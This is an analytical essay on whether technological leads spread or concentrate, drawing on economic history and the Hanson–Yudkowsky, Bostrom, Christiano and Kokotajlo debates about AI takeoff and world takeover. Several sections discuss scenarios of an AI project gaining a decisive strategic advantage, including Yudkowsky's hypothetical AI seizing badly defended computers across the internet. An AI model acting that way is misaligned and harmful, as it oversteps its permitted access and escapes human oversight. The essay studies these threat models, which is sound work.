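# Do technological leads concentrate or spread? Evidence from economic history

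## What a technological lead is and how it is measured

A technological lead is the distance between the most advanced user of a technology and the next. Britain had such a lead in steam power and cotton spinning in the early nineteenth century, and the United States had one in mass production by the early twentieth. Economic historians study these episodes mainly to explain why some countries grew rich before others. Writers on artificial intelligence use the same history to ask what happens when one company or country is the first to get a transformative technology, meaning one that changes the whole economy as steam power did. The leader might keep the gains and use them to pull further ahead, or others might soon share them.

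Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Some people measure a lead in years, others in output per worker or in share of the world economy, and a lead can grow by one of these measures without growing by the rest.

### Years, productivity and share of output

A lead in time is the number of years a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. Nobody can know that number in advance, so economists often count backwards. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, took a country's use of a technology per head in a given year and counted the years since the United States was last at that level. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, which puts it 41 years behind. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per head as the United States in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The same method works for income.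 China's GDP (total output) per head in 2000 matched that of the United States in 1894.

A lead can be counted backwards, as the years since the leader was at the follower's current level, or forwards, as the years until the follower reaches the leader's current level. The two counts agree only when the follower grows at the pace the leader once did. South Korea grew much faster. In 1950 its income per head was 183 years behind America's on the backward count. By 2000 it was only 34 years behind, at the American level of 1966. It had therefore passed the American level of 1950 already, so the forward lead in 1950 was under fifty years.

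Productivity here means output per worker, and the lead is the ratio of the leader's figure to the follower's. Figures for the distant past are reconstructions. Allen (2011), in *Technology and the Great Divergence*, estimated output per worker in seventeen countries back to 1820 by starting from modern data for 1965 and 1990 and working backwards with historical national accounts. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reports that Fukao and colleagues revised Japan's growth rates downwards, which raised the estimate of its income per head in 1874 by 34 percent. Because revisions can be this large, small leads in nineteenth-century data deserve little weight.

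The leader's share of world output is its total production divided by the world's. This share depends on the number of workers and on how much each produces, so Luxembourg can be among the most productive countries and still account for almost none of world output. Arguments about domination depend mainly on this measure, since a country pays for its factories and armies out of its total output.

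Take an invented world of two countries, Alba and Borea, at two dates a century apart.

| | Year 0 | Year 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alba's output per worker | 100 | 400 |
| Borea's output per worker | 80 | 200 |
| Workers in Alba | 10 million | 10 million |
| Workers in Borea | 20 million | 40 million |
| Years Borea needs to reach Alba's present level | 40 | 20 |
| Alba's productivity as a multiple of Borea's | 1.25 | 2 |
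| Alba's share of world output | 38% | 33% |

Alba's lead has grown by one measure and shrunk by two others. Alba was 25 percent more productive than Borea and is now twice as productive. But Borea trails by half as many years as before, and Alba's share of world output has fallen because Borea's workforce doubled.

A follower can get closer to the leader in years and still fall further behind in output per worker, if growth speeds up enough. If two countries follow the same path T years apart, and output per worker on that path grows at a yearly rate g, then the leader's productivity is (1 + g)^T times the follower's. A ten-year lead gives a ratio of 1.22 at 2 percent growth and nearly 14 at 30 percent, the rate above which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls the growth of world output "explosive".

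The measures have also diverged in historical data. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, put average income in Western countries at 1.9 times that of non-Western countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Historians call this widening, most of which took place in the nineteenth century, the Great Divergence. Between 1950 and 2000, however, Comin and colleagues found that the countries furthest behind the United States in years tended to cut their lag the most, even though standard studies find no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. Both findings can be true because the standard studies compare countries over the same dates, whereas the lag in years compares a poor country with the United States at the time when the United States was equally poor.

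Even when productivity is the measure, the leader can depend on the sector. By Broadberry's figures, American output per worker around 1870 was more than 10 percent below Britain's across the whole economy, but American industry was already ahead. Britain's overall lead came from services and from having only 22 percent of its workforce in agriculture, where output per worker was lower, compared with about half in the United States. The most productive country may also not be the most inventive. Broadberry (1994), in *Technological Leadership and Productivity Leadership in Manufacturing since the Industrial Revolution*, argues that American factory workers have been the most productive since the early nineteenth century, while technological leadership passed from Britain to the United States and then to Germany and Japan. He attributes the American productivity lead to mass production, which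 suited a country with plentiful resources and buyers willing to accept standard goods.

### How a lead spreads, and what it would take to dominate

Leads shrink through diffusion, which the United Nations agency WIPO defines in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* as the process that carries new ideas from early inventors to widespread users. Diffusion can happen within a country or between countries. A country can adopt a technology early but use it little, so economists separate the adoption lag (the years from invention to first use in that country) from how intensively the country uses the technology afterwards.

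General-purpose technologies matter most to this question. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) gave the standard definition of the term, which is a technology that many industries use as an input, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes research in those industries more productive as it improves. The more productive research in turn makes further improvement of the technology worthwhile. The paper's examples are steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors.

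Electric motors show why the last part of the definition matters. Their share of installed horsepower in American manufacturing rose from less than 5 percent at the turn of the twentieth century to over 80 percent by 1930. Motors made power cheaper, and they also let engineers rearrange factories. A steam-driven factory had to group its machines around the engine, because belts and shafts carried the power. With a small motor on each machine, engineers could lay out the floor in whatever order suited the work. Factory owners developed these new layouts, and the makers of motors could not collect all the gains from them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat this as a problem for growth, since each side invests too little when the other captures part of the return. It is also a problem for a would-be monopolist, because much of the value of a general-purpose technology arises in other people's businesses.

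The opposite extreme from full diffusion is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, builds on this definition. No particular number of years or percentage of output marks the threshold, and it changes over time. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, according to the same entry, because the winner may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

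### Who holds the lead

The holder of a lead may be a firm, a project, a country, or a group of countries acting together. Evidence about one kind of holder is often weak evidence about another.

A country can lead without having a dominant firm. According to Broadberry, the major British industries between 1870 and 1914 consisted of large numbers of small firms clustered in the same districts. When a technique passed from one mill to its neighbour, the first mill lost its edge, but Britain's lead was unaffected. Gaps between projects are also usually shorter than gaps between countries. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, that leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. National lags in electricity or cars often run to several decades. These figures measure different things,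 since a race between projects ends with the first working version, while a national lag depends on how much people use the technology.

The size of the group that holds a lead also matters. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage outweighs its smallness. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the US share, would need only to triple its output while output elsewhere stayed the same.

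Coordination is easier for smaller actors. Forethought argues that a company can more easily refuse every sale that would hand its technology to others. Inside a country, rival firms compete to sell abroad, and a government that wants to stop them must give up revenue and override its own businesses. An alliance starts with the most output (the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's), but its members may fear that some of them will later break away and do to the rest what the alliance did to outsiders. A company, however, is subject to a government that has strong reason to intervene if the company grows powerful enough to threaten it. So we can't infer from a firm's failure to hold on to an invention that a determined state would also fail, or from any success an alliance has with export controls that a company could manage alone.

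Whether the holder of a lead acts as a single agent also matters. Grace observes that copies of an AI program could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different parties controlled different copies.

### The three industrial revolutions

Most of the evidence comes from three periods. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) dates the main inventions of the first to 1750–1830, those of the second to 1870–1900, and those of the third to 1960 onwards. The effect on output came later. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam arrived only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small fraction of the economy. Most of the timeline's invention dates for the second and third periods are the ones Comin and colleagues use.

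| Period | Leading countries | Technologies | Landmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From about 1780 | Britain | Steam power, cotton machinery, railways | After 1830: steam begins to raise output noticeably. Mid-century: height of British economic leadership |
| From about 1870 | United States and Germany | Electricity, internal combustion engine, telephone, chemicals | 1876: telephone. 1882: Edison lights Pearl Street in New York. 1885: Benz's motor car. 1906: the United States replaces Britain as the frontier country in Gordon's series. 1908: Ford's Model T |
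| From about 1960 | United States, with others ahead in some uses | Computers, internet, mobile phones | 1973: first personal computers with Intel microprocessors. 1983: standard internet protocol. 1996–2004: brief revival of American productivity growth. 2002: 32 countries use more mobile phones per head than the United States |

British income per head grew by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, which is slow by modern standards. At that rate, a country fifty years ahead of another would have an income per head only about 27 percent higher. Broadberry attributes Britain's rise less to fast growth than to how rarely its economy shrank.

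### What past cases can test

History can test much of the argument, because it includes attempts to keep machines secret, followers who copied quickly or failed to, and evidence of how much of the world economy the leaders ended up with. But three industrial revolutions are a tiny sample, and the cases are not independent. Comin and colleagues compared national lags across ten technologies and found an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the lags rose and fell exactly in step. The correlation between electricity in 1950 and personal computers in 2002 was 0.82, so countries that were slow to electrify were mostly slow to computerise half a century later. Both lags may have the same cause, such as weak schooling, in which case they are not two separate confirmations of a theory.

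The choice of period also affects the conclusions. Davidson notes that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while the growth of world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000. A historian who starts in 1870 studies leads during a time of steady growth and may assume that growth is always steady. Researchers have not settled whether the industrial revolution itself broke with the longer trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, though it includes a rough plot that puts the revolution almost exactly on the trend. Gordon suspects that the progress of the past 250 years may turn out to be unique.

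The largest gap in the record is that nobody has yet observed an economy run by machines. In the industrial revolutions, a country could turn extra output into more machines, but it still needed people to run them, and populations grow slowly. Forethought starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI and robots able to do both mental and physical work, would remove that limit. Output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would become superexponential, with the percentage rate itself rising over time. The long acceleration of growth before modern times is a partial precedent. Davidson explains it by a similar loop, in which more output supported more people, until birth rates fell as countries grew richer. That loop took generations, whereas Forethought estimates that with machthe stock of physical capital might double in about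 a year. There is no historical evidence on whether technology spreads between economies growing that fast.

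## The view that leads spread: Hanson's comparison of past growth transitions

The economist Robin Hanson argued in two blog posts of June 2008 that the advantage of being first has shrunk over the history of life. He looks at a much longer period than the three industrial revolutions and sees long stretches of steady growth, interrupted by perhaps four sudden moves to a faster rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He calls these moves "singularities", though "growth transitions" is a plainer name. If another is coming, perhaps through AI, he asks how much the first group to reach it would gain over everyone else.

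### What each group of first movers gained

Hanson begins *History of Transition Inequality* with multicellular organisms, whose first lineage was probably tiny and soon dominated life on Earth. Some groups of early humans also replaced nearly all others. At several points, at most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone alive today, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones.

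Invading farmers supplied a smaller share of the population that followed, about 20 to 50 percent in Europe, Africa and Bali by Hanson's figures. The earlier inhabitants supplied the rest because they copied the invaders' methods quickly enough to survive.

Hanson treats Western Europe as the first mover in the transition to industry. He estimates that it had about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500 and about 4 percent in 2008, but many descendants of Western Europeans live in the Americas and elsewhere. He thinks these descendants probably make up no more than half of humanity, and concludes that Western Europeans gained "less than a relative factor of 2.5" in numbers.

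Hanson's own inputs give a factor of about 2.8 (50 percent divided by 18 percent), slightly more than 2.5, which would need a ceiling of 45 percent. The choice of comparison makes a bigger difference, because the 2.8 compares Western Europeans with a world average that includes them. Everyone else's share fell from 82 to 50 percent on the same assumptions, so Western Europeans gained up to 4.6-fold relative to everyone else.

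Differences in group size also distort Hanson's comparison. A group that starts with 18 percent of humanity can raise its share at most 5.6-fold, to 100 percent, while a band of a few thousand can raise its share far more. Some of the decline Hanson finds therefore comes from choosing a much larger group as the first mover in the latest case. He gives no starting share for the farmers, so we can't calculate their factor on the same basis.

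The answer changes again with the thing one counts.

| Measure | Change for the first movers |
| --- | --- |
| People living in Western Europe as a share of the world, 1500–2008 | Down from 18% to 4% |
| Descendants of Western Europeans, relative to the world average | Up to 2.8-fold gain |
| Descendants of Western Europeans, relative to everyone else | Up to 4.6-fold gain |
| Income per head in Western countries relative to non-Western ones, 1820–2000 | 3.8-fold gain |

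The last row follows from Comin and Mestieri's estimates of the Great Divergence. A gain in income multiplies any gain in numbers, so counting descendants understates the advantage in total output, as Hanson grants in a single sentence. The change is starker over a longer span. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, finds that today's rich countries were poorer than Asia and Africa in the year 1000, and puts the gap between the United States and Africa at 20 to 1 when he wrote. Five industrial nations produced about 45 percent of world output by 1900, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World’s GDP, 1CE*.

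Descendants are an even worse guide to political power. Britain ruled India for generations but left few descendants there, so the largest colony in its empire adds little to Hanson's count. A reader commented on the post that power was the inequality that mattered. I think the reader is right if the question is whether one actor could dominate the others. But we can at least estimate descendants for early humans and farmers, who left no records of their output.

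### Why the advantage might shrink

A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three causes for the pattern.

The first cause concerns generations. Suppose the leader's head start lasts a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double, say a tenth. If the economy doubles every thousand years, the head start lasts a century, and for about four generations the leaders can raise more children than their neighbours. If it doubles every twenty years, the head start lasts two years, too short for any family to grow much. Hanson admits that this cause is sensitive to how long a generation lasts. He expects the economy to double every week to month after the next transition. A tenth of a month is about three days. A program that could copy itself every hour would go through 72 generations in that time, so for software this cause could favour the leader.

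His second cause is that people have become better at sharing information. An animal with a useful mutation can't teach it to a rival species, so the mutation spreads only as its carriers displace the others. But a hunter can learn to plant seeds by watching a farmer. As copying gets easier, whoever had the idea first keeps less of a lasting advantage.

The third is interdependence, because a group can't easily displace the people it trades with. Hanson's example is Britain, which started the industrial revolution but "did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe", while Western Europe "gained more substantially relative to outsiders". He infers that small groups will find it harder to displace others as the world becomes interdependent on larger scales.

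The British example can support either side, depending on whether one country or a group of countries holds the lead. Britain's lead over its neighbours spread, which is evidence against a single country keeping a transformative technology to itself. But Western Europe as a group pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, so a reader worried about an alliance of rich countries with advanced AI, rather than a single company, could cite the same sentence as a warning.

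Hanson concludes that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, far short of an AI in a basement taking over the world. "Moderate" is relative here, since even the industrial transition, the mildest in his series, came with the Great Divergence.

### What makes a winner's margin large or small

Hanson returned to the subject that November, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the exchange, including a post called *Friendliness Factors*. In it Hanson asks readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. How much better will the best product be than the others? He lists fifteen factors, of which these bear most directly on technological leads:

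| Factor | Effect on the winner's margin | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lumpy design | Larger | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, which one firm may get right and the others wrong |
| Cumulative advantage | Larger | Winning once makes it easier to win again |
| Grabbing resources first | Larger | A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth |
| Legal barriers | Larger | The law may stop rivals from sharing information or parts |
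| Information leaks | Smaller | Rivals copy the best design |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Rivals can understand and use what leaks |
| Interdependence | Smaller | The winner buys from other firms, which share in its gains |
| Many niches | Smaller | Each firm can adapt to different customers and survive |

When more firms compete, the best firm's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average firm grows. So with many competitors, the best firm may be barely ahead of the second best and still far ahead of most others.

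The first form of life eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas farming and industry left many survivors. Hanson attributes this change mainly to information becoming "much leakier", partly because of shared standards.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added others, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focuses mostly on that factor and cumulative advantage. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. The list doesn't weight the factors, so both men could accept all of them and still expect opposite outcomes from AI.

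### Engelbart's team

Hanson tests the idea of cumulative advantage against a real team, but first describes an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

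In Hanson's view, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He then led a skilled team that pursued the plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had seen what computers, the most powerful invention of his century, could do long before almost anyone else, and he had working systems. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

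Hanson doubts that a few more insights, or even a trip forward in time to see modern software, would have saved the project. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team that shuts itself off loses access to them.

Yudkowsky's explanation is instead that too little of each improvement went into making the next one. He gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and runs on itself. It becomes 20 percent faster, the extra speed lets it find a few more savings, and the total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8, before leveling off at 25. In general, if each gain produces a further gain k times as large, the total stays finite when k is below 1 and grows without limit when k is 1 or more. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's k was low because a mouse and a text editor helped people type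 up their ideas but did little for the thinking that produced them.

Yudkowsky also argues that small teams struggle because they get most of the advances they use from the rest of the world. If a group makes only 1 percent of the advances it uses, a 50 percent rise in its own productivity speeds up its progress by half a percent. He grants that no individual, group or country ever turned an advantage in computing into a lasting lead that let it take over, but claims that a machine able to do the inventing itself would be different.

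Hanson found the low estimate of k hard to believe because it implied that an office worker with modern software was only about 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better software. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as feeding back on themselves, when many ordinary inventions widen the range of things people can improve.

Engelbart's failure is decent evidence that a head start on a general-purpose technology is not enough for a small team to succeed. It is weak evidence about secrecy, because he never tried to keep his work to himself and showed the best of it to a hall full of potential competitors.

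### Christiano's faster industrial revolution

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's by considering how people develop technology. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence first. That version would already transform the world, bringing growth and military capabilities almost as great as those of the full version. Whoever finished the full version would then face rivals who already had nearly the same powers.

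By 2019 Christiano was saying that he expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. This view is about how widely growth is shared, and it is compatible with very fast growth. His test for a "slow" takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

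Christiano has since become less sure that takeoff will be slow by this test. In a comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 40–50 percent, with almost all of it close to the boundary between slow and fast. He starts from a simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, which together with human growth had already more than doubled the total. Tripling every year is therefore close to the boundary. Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that, though he expected the remaining need for human work to slow this growth. He still gave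 less than 10 percent to scenarios in which powerful AI arrives almost without warning.

Christiano doubts that a company could pull ahead, because one that refuses to sell its technology earns less than rivals that sell theirs, so it can buy fewer computers and fund less research. In a fast-growing economy this disadvantage compounds, because its earlier investors are soon poor compared with the people funding its rivals. To have more computing power than all others combined, a company would need a large share of the world's spending, and he says an actor that large would be a coalition of states.

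But when critics pressed him on hoarding, Christiano conceded that a major power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. The commercial penalty for hoarding is much weaker for a government, which can tax its whole economy to fund a secret project, so the project's budget grows with the economy. Even if Hanson is right about an AI in a basement, a large country might still pull ahead.

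### Whether the pattern survives a change of cause

Yudkowsky objects mainly to Hanson's method. Hanson takes what he calls an outside view, forecasting from similar past cases and distrusting detailed stories about the new one. In his reply, Yudkowsky accepts this method for problems with similar causes, such as estimating when a project will finish, but rejects it when the causes change.

His example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he was willing to extend the trend to 2015, but that trend was produced by engineers thinking at human speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect progress to speed up, and he would not see sixty years of steady data as a reason to doubt it. He doesn't estimate by how much. He thinks that when the causes of a trend change, we can draw only loose conclusions, and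 only where the arguments strongly favor one side.

The same objection applies to Hanson's three causes, though not equally. Hanson conceded that the first would no longer hold if generations become short. The second depends on how easily rivals can copy AI. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that farming and industrial methods are easy to reverse-engineer, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server. The third, interdependence, protects others only as long as the leader needs their chips, electricity and labour. How well the past decline predicts the next transition therefore depends on whether these causes still hold, but none of this proves that the next leader would win by more.

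Hanson denied that he was drawing surface analogies, since any forecast has to ignore some details and keep others. Someone who wants to know how hard a hammer is to carry needs its weight and volume, while someone choosing wall art needs its colour. To analyse a sudden rise in growth, he preferred concepts that thousands of economists had tested on other cases to a new theory of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that the choice of category was itself in dispute. He thought that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word came close to assuming the conclusion.

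Hanson had already asked in June how Yudkowsky's theory fitted the past. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when an innovation improves the process of innovation itself, citing sex and science as examples. Hanson objected that farming and industry raised growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, yet neither fits the theory well. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little for crops. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson asked why the next such innovation should speed things up if earlier ones hadn't reliably done so. In November Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to explain how fast useful designs improve, and that population and output track this only loosely. Hanson thought this answer made the theory hard to trust.

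I think Hanson has the stronger case on the evidence, because he at least said what he would expect to find in the record. In June he had also complained that Yudkowsky's theory was about growth rates and did not yet address how unequal the gains would be. But Hanson's own series is very short. His evidence that the first movers' advantage fell comes mostly from humans, farming and industry, and he measures the advantage differently in each case.

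When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth transitions stopped, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. Yet he gave less than a 1 percent chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent. Hanson's two estimates are consistent because the pattern could break in many ways that leave nobody in charge. For example, growth might slow down, or it might speed up in many countries at once.

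## The view that one project or country could pull away

Hanson's low estimate was a reply to the worry that an AI able to do AI research would keep improving its own ability to do that research, all within one project. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, so that income compounds instead of staying the same each year. He expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, because a smooth path between the two would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

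An AI could also go from slow to fast growth without any clever new idea. Yudkowsky imagines one that improves so slowly that it needs fifty years to finish the changes it has already planned. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or rents more computers. Each later improvement to its code runs on perhaps ten thousand times as much hardware, so it is more likely to lead to another. Similarly, adding more uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

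Yudkowsky's argument that the gains would stay in one place relied on the state of AI in 2008. A programmer could download data for a new system but couldn't import what another system had learned, because programs with different designs had no common way to represent it. Improvements to code were just as hard to transfer. Such transfers have since become much easier. Forethought points out that anyone who buys access to an AI model can train another model on its output, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Yudkowsky also considered a world in which AIs trade skills freely, and he expected biological humans to fall behind there too, since nobody can upgrade a brain. That is a reason to worry about AIs in general, but it doesn't support the view that one project would pull ahead of its rivals.

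Hanson thought such feedback was common in ordinary economies, and noted that few companies that forecast explosive growth from it ever achieve that growth. He would expect one place to jump ahead of the rest only if the barriers to sharing information resembled those between humans and chimpanzees more than those between early farmers and their neighbours.

### Bostrom on the length of the takeoff

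In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project pulls away depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, because rival projects are usually further apart than that. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, he puts the gap between the superpowers at between one month and five years. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and none will get far ahead. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thinks either outcome is possible.

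Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart, as Grace highlights in her summary. Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year. For the first nine months, people and other resources outside the AI produce most of the improvement. The AI then reaches what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and it reaches superintelligence three months later. A project with a six-month head start would finish while its rival was still three months short of the crossover.

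Bostrom also gives a simple model of why progress would speed up at that point. The rate of improvement is the effort going into the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the AI's capability, O the effort and R the difficulty. Suppose the outside effort is a constant, c, and R falls as the AI improves, so that R = 1/I. Before the AI contributes anything, dI/dt = cI, and capability doubles at regular intervals, which he sets at eighteen months. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals c, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Just under eighteen months after the crossover, the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then.

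Now put a rival on the same curve, six months behind. The capabilities below are multiples of the level at the crossover.

| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival | Leader as a multiple of rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 |

The lead in time stays at six months, but the lead in capability grows from about 25% to 260-fold. Almost all of that growth comes in the last month, as the curve approaches infinity. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and warns that physical limits would stop a real AI before that point. How decisive a six-month lead would be therefore depends on how capable an AI can become before it reaches those limits, which nobody knows.

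The model also leaves out copying. Bostrom accepts that copying helps followers relative to the leader, but he doubts that this advantage keeps growing as the gap widens, because a follower using much older technology may be unable to use the leader's latest ideas. A leader far enough ahead might also sabotage its rivals, and an AI has no disgruntled employees for them to hire away.

Most of his historical examples are evidence against one project pulling away. Although China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, the Cold War gaps lasted five years at most, and he accepts that technology now spreads faster than it used to. So his case for concentration holds only if takeoff shortens even more than the gaps between projects have. He also distinguishes the people who build an AI from those who control it. A government that saw a takeoff coming would probably nationalise the project,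 and the company's lead would then become the country's.

Grace questions whether a leading project would want to keep its technology to itself. Someone who had invented writing alone would probably have been wrong to hoard it, because writing is of little use to a person with nobody to write to. Yet the inventor might have thought it an ideal tool for a private takeover, since it speeds up almost every kind of learning. Grace expects it to be obvious when the time comes whether selling or hoarding is better, though it is hard to tell in advance.

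### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) puts the chance that a single AI project could take over the world at 30 percent or more, even in the slow takeoff that Christiano forecasts, which ought to be the safest case. He accepts Christiano's view that this takeoff would be something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

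Kokotajlo starts with war. He imagines giving countries Elo ratings like those used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He claims that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. In his view, the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships had arrived, and later ships made those obsolete in turn. In a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, the newer side would keep winning until it ran out of ammunition. Small, advanced countries also conquered much larger empires. No great power ever got thirty years ahead of the others, but he thinks one that did could have taken over the world.

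Kokotajlo's ratings in these comparisons are guesses rather than measurements from actual battles, and he says he is not a historian. A new type of warship may be able to sink every older ship afloat, but it can't occupy a continent. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials that the economy of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used its industry. The same reader pointed to the American war in Afghanistan, where most of the other side's serious weapons dated from the 1980s. The United States had roughly the lead that Kokotajlo describes but still lost politically.

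Situational Awareness' *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War as its example of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology that proved decisive. This is better evidence than a hypothetical war, but a large coalition won in 1991, and its task of driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait was far more limited than ruling the world.

If 30 years would have been enough in the industrial era, Kokotajlo reasons, then a lead of 3 years would be enough at 10 times the pace, and 0.3 years at 100 times. Leads of that length are common in technology today. He thinks a project could keep such a lead, partly because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Companies can also survive for years without selling much. He notes that DeepMind was losing about a billion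 dollars a year for its parent company. Britain tried and failed to keep its machines at home during the Industrial Revolution, but he argues that a whole economy leaks far more than one project.

Kokotajlo built a simple model to show why a project might not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined before it could take over, as people often told him it would. In the model, several projects discover ideas and either publish them for everyone to use or hoard them. Other projects can use a hoarded idea only if they find it independently. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has hoarded 100 while the next project has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and its rival 1,010, even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more than either. If having more ideas makes a project faster at finding new ones, the leader's margin of 90 will grow.

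### The mistake about hoarded ideas

A few months later Kokotajlo found a flaw in the argument that he says none of his critics had spotted. His model showed that the leader's margin would grow when measured in ideas. But his argument about conquest depended on a lead measured in years, and a given lead in ideas amounts to fewer years when everyone is finding ideas faster.

Suppose a project has a three-year lead in a world that produces 10 ideas a year, and the pace then rises to 100 a year.

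| | 10 ideas a year | 100 ideas a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead needed for conquest, on Kokotajlo's view | 30 years | 3 years |
| The same lead in ideas | 300 | 300 |
| Ideas the leader has hoarded | 30 | 30 |
| The leader's actual lead | 3 years | 0.3 years |

The faster pace shortens both the lead the project needs and the lead it has in the same proportion, so the project still has a tenth of the ideas it needs. To keep its three-year lead, it would have to increase its hoard from 30 ideas to 300. Kokotajlo thinks this is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

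He compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. This would happen if every project kept all its discoveries to itself. More realistically, the leader would find perhaps 10 percent of its new ideas itself and take the other 90 percent from public research, which its rivals can use too. This public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The front car gains a little more distance, but the second car reaches any given point much sooner after it.

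Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a project could easily keep its lead through a takeoff. He still believes that the lead needed for conquest shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of a few months to three years are common. A project's prospects then depend on how much of the research it does. He suggested that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably take over.

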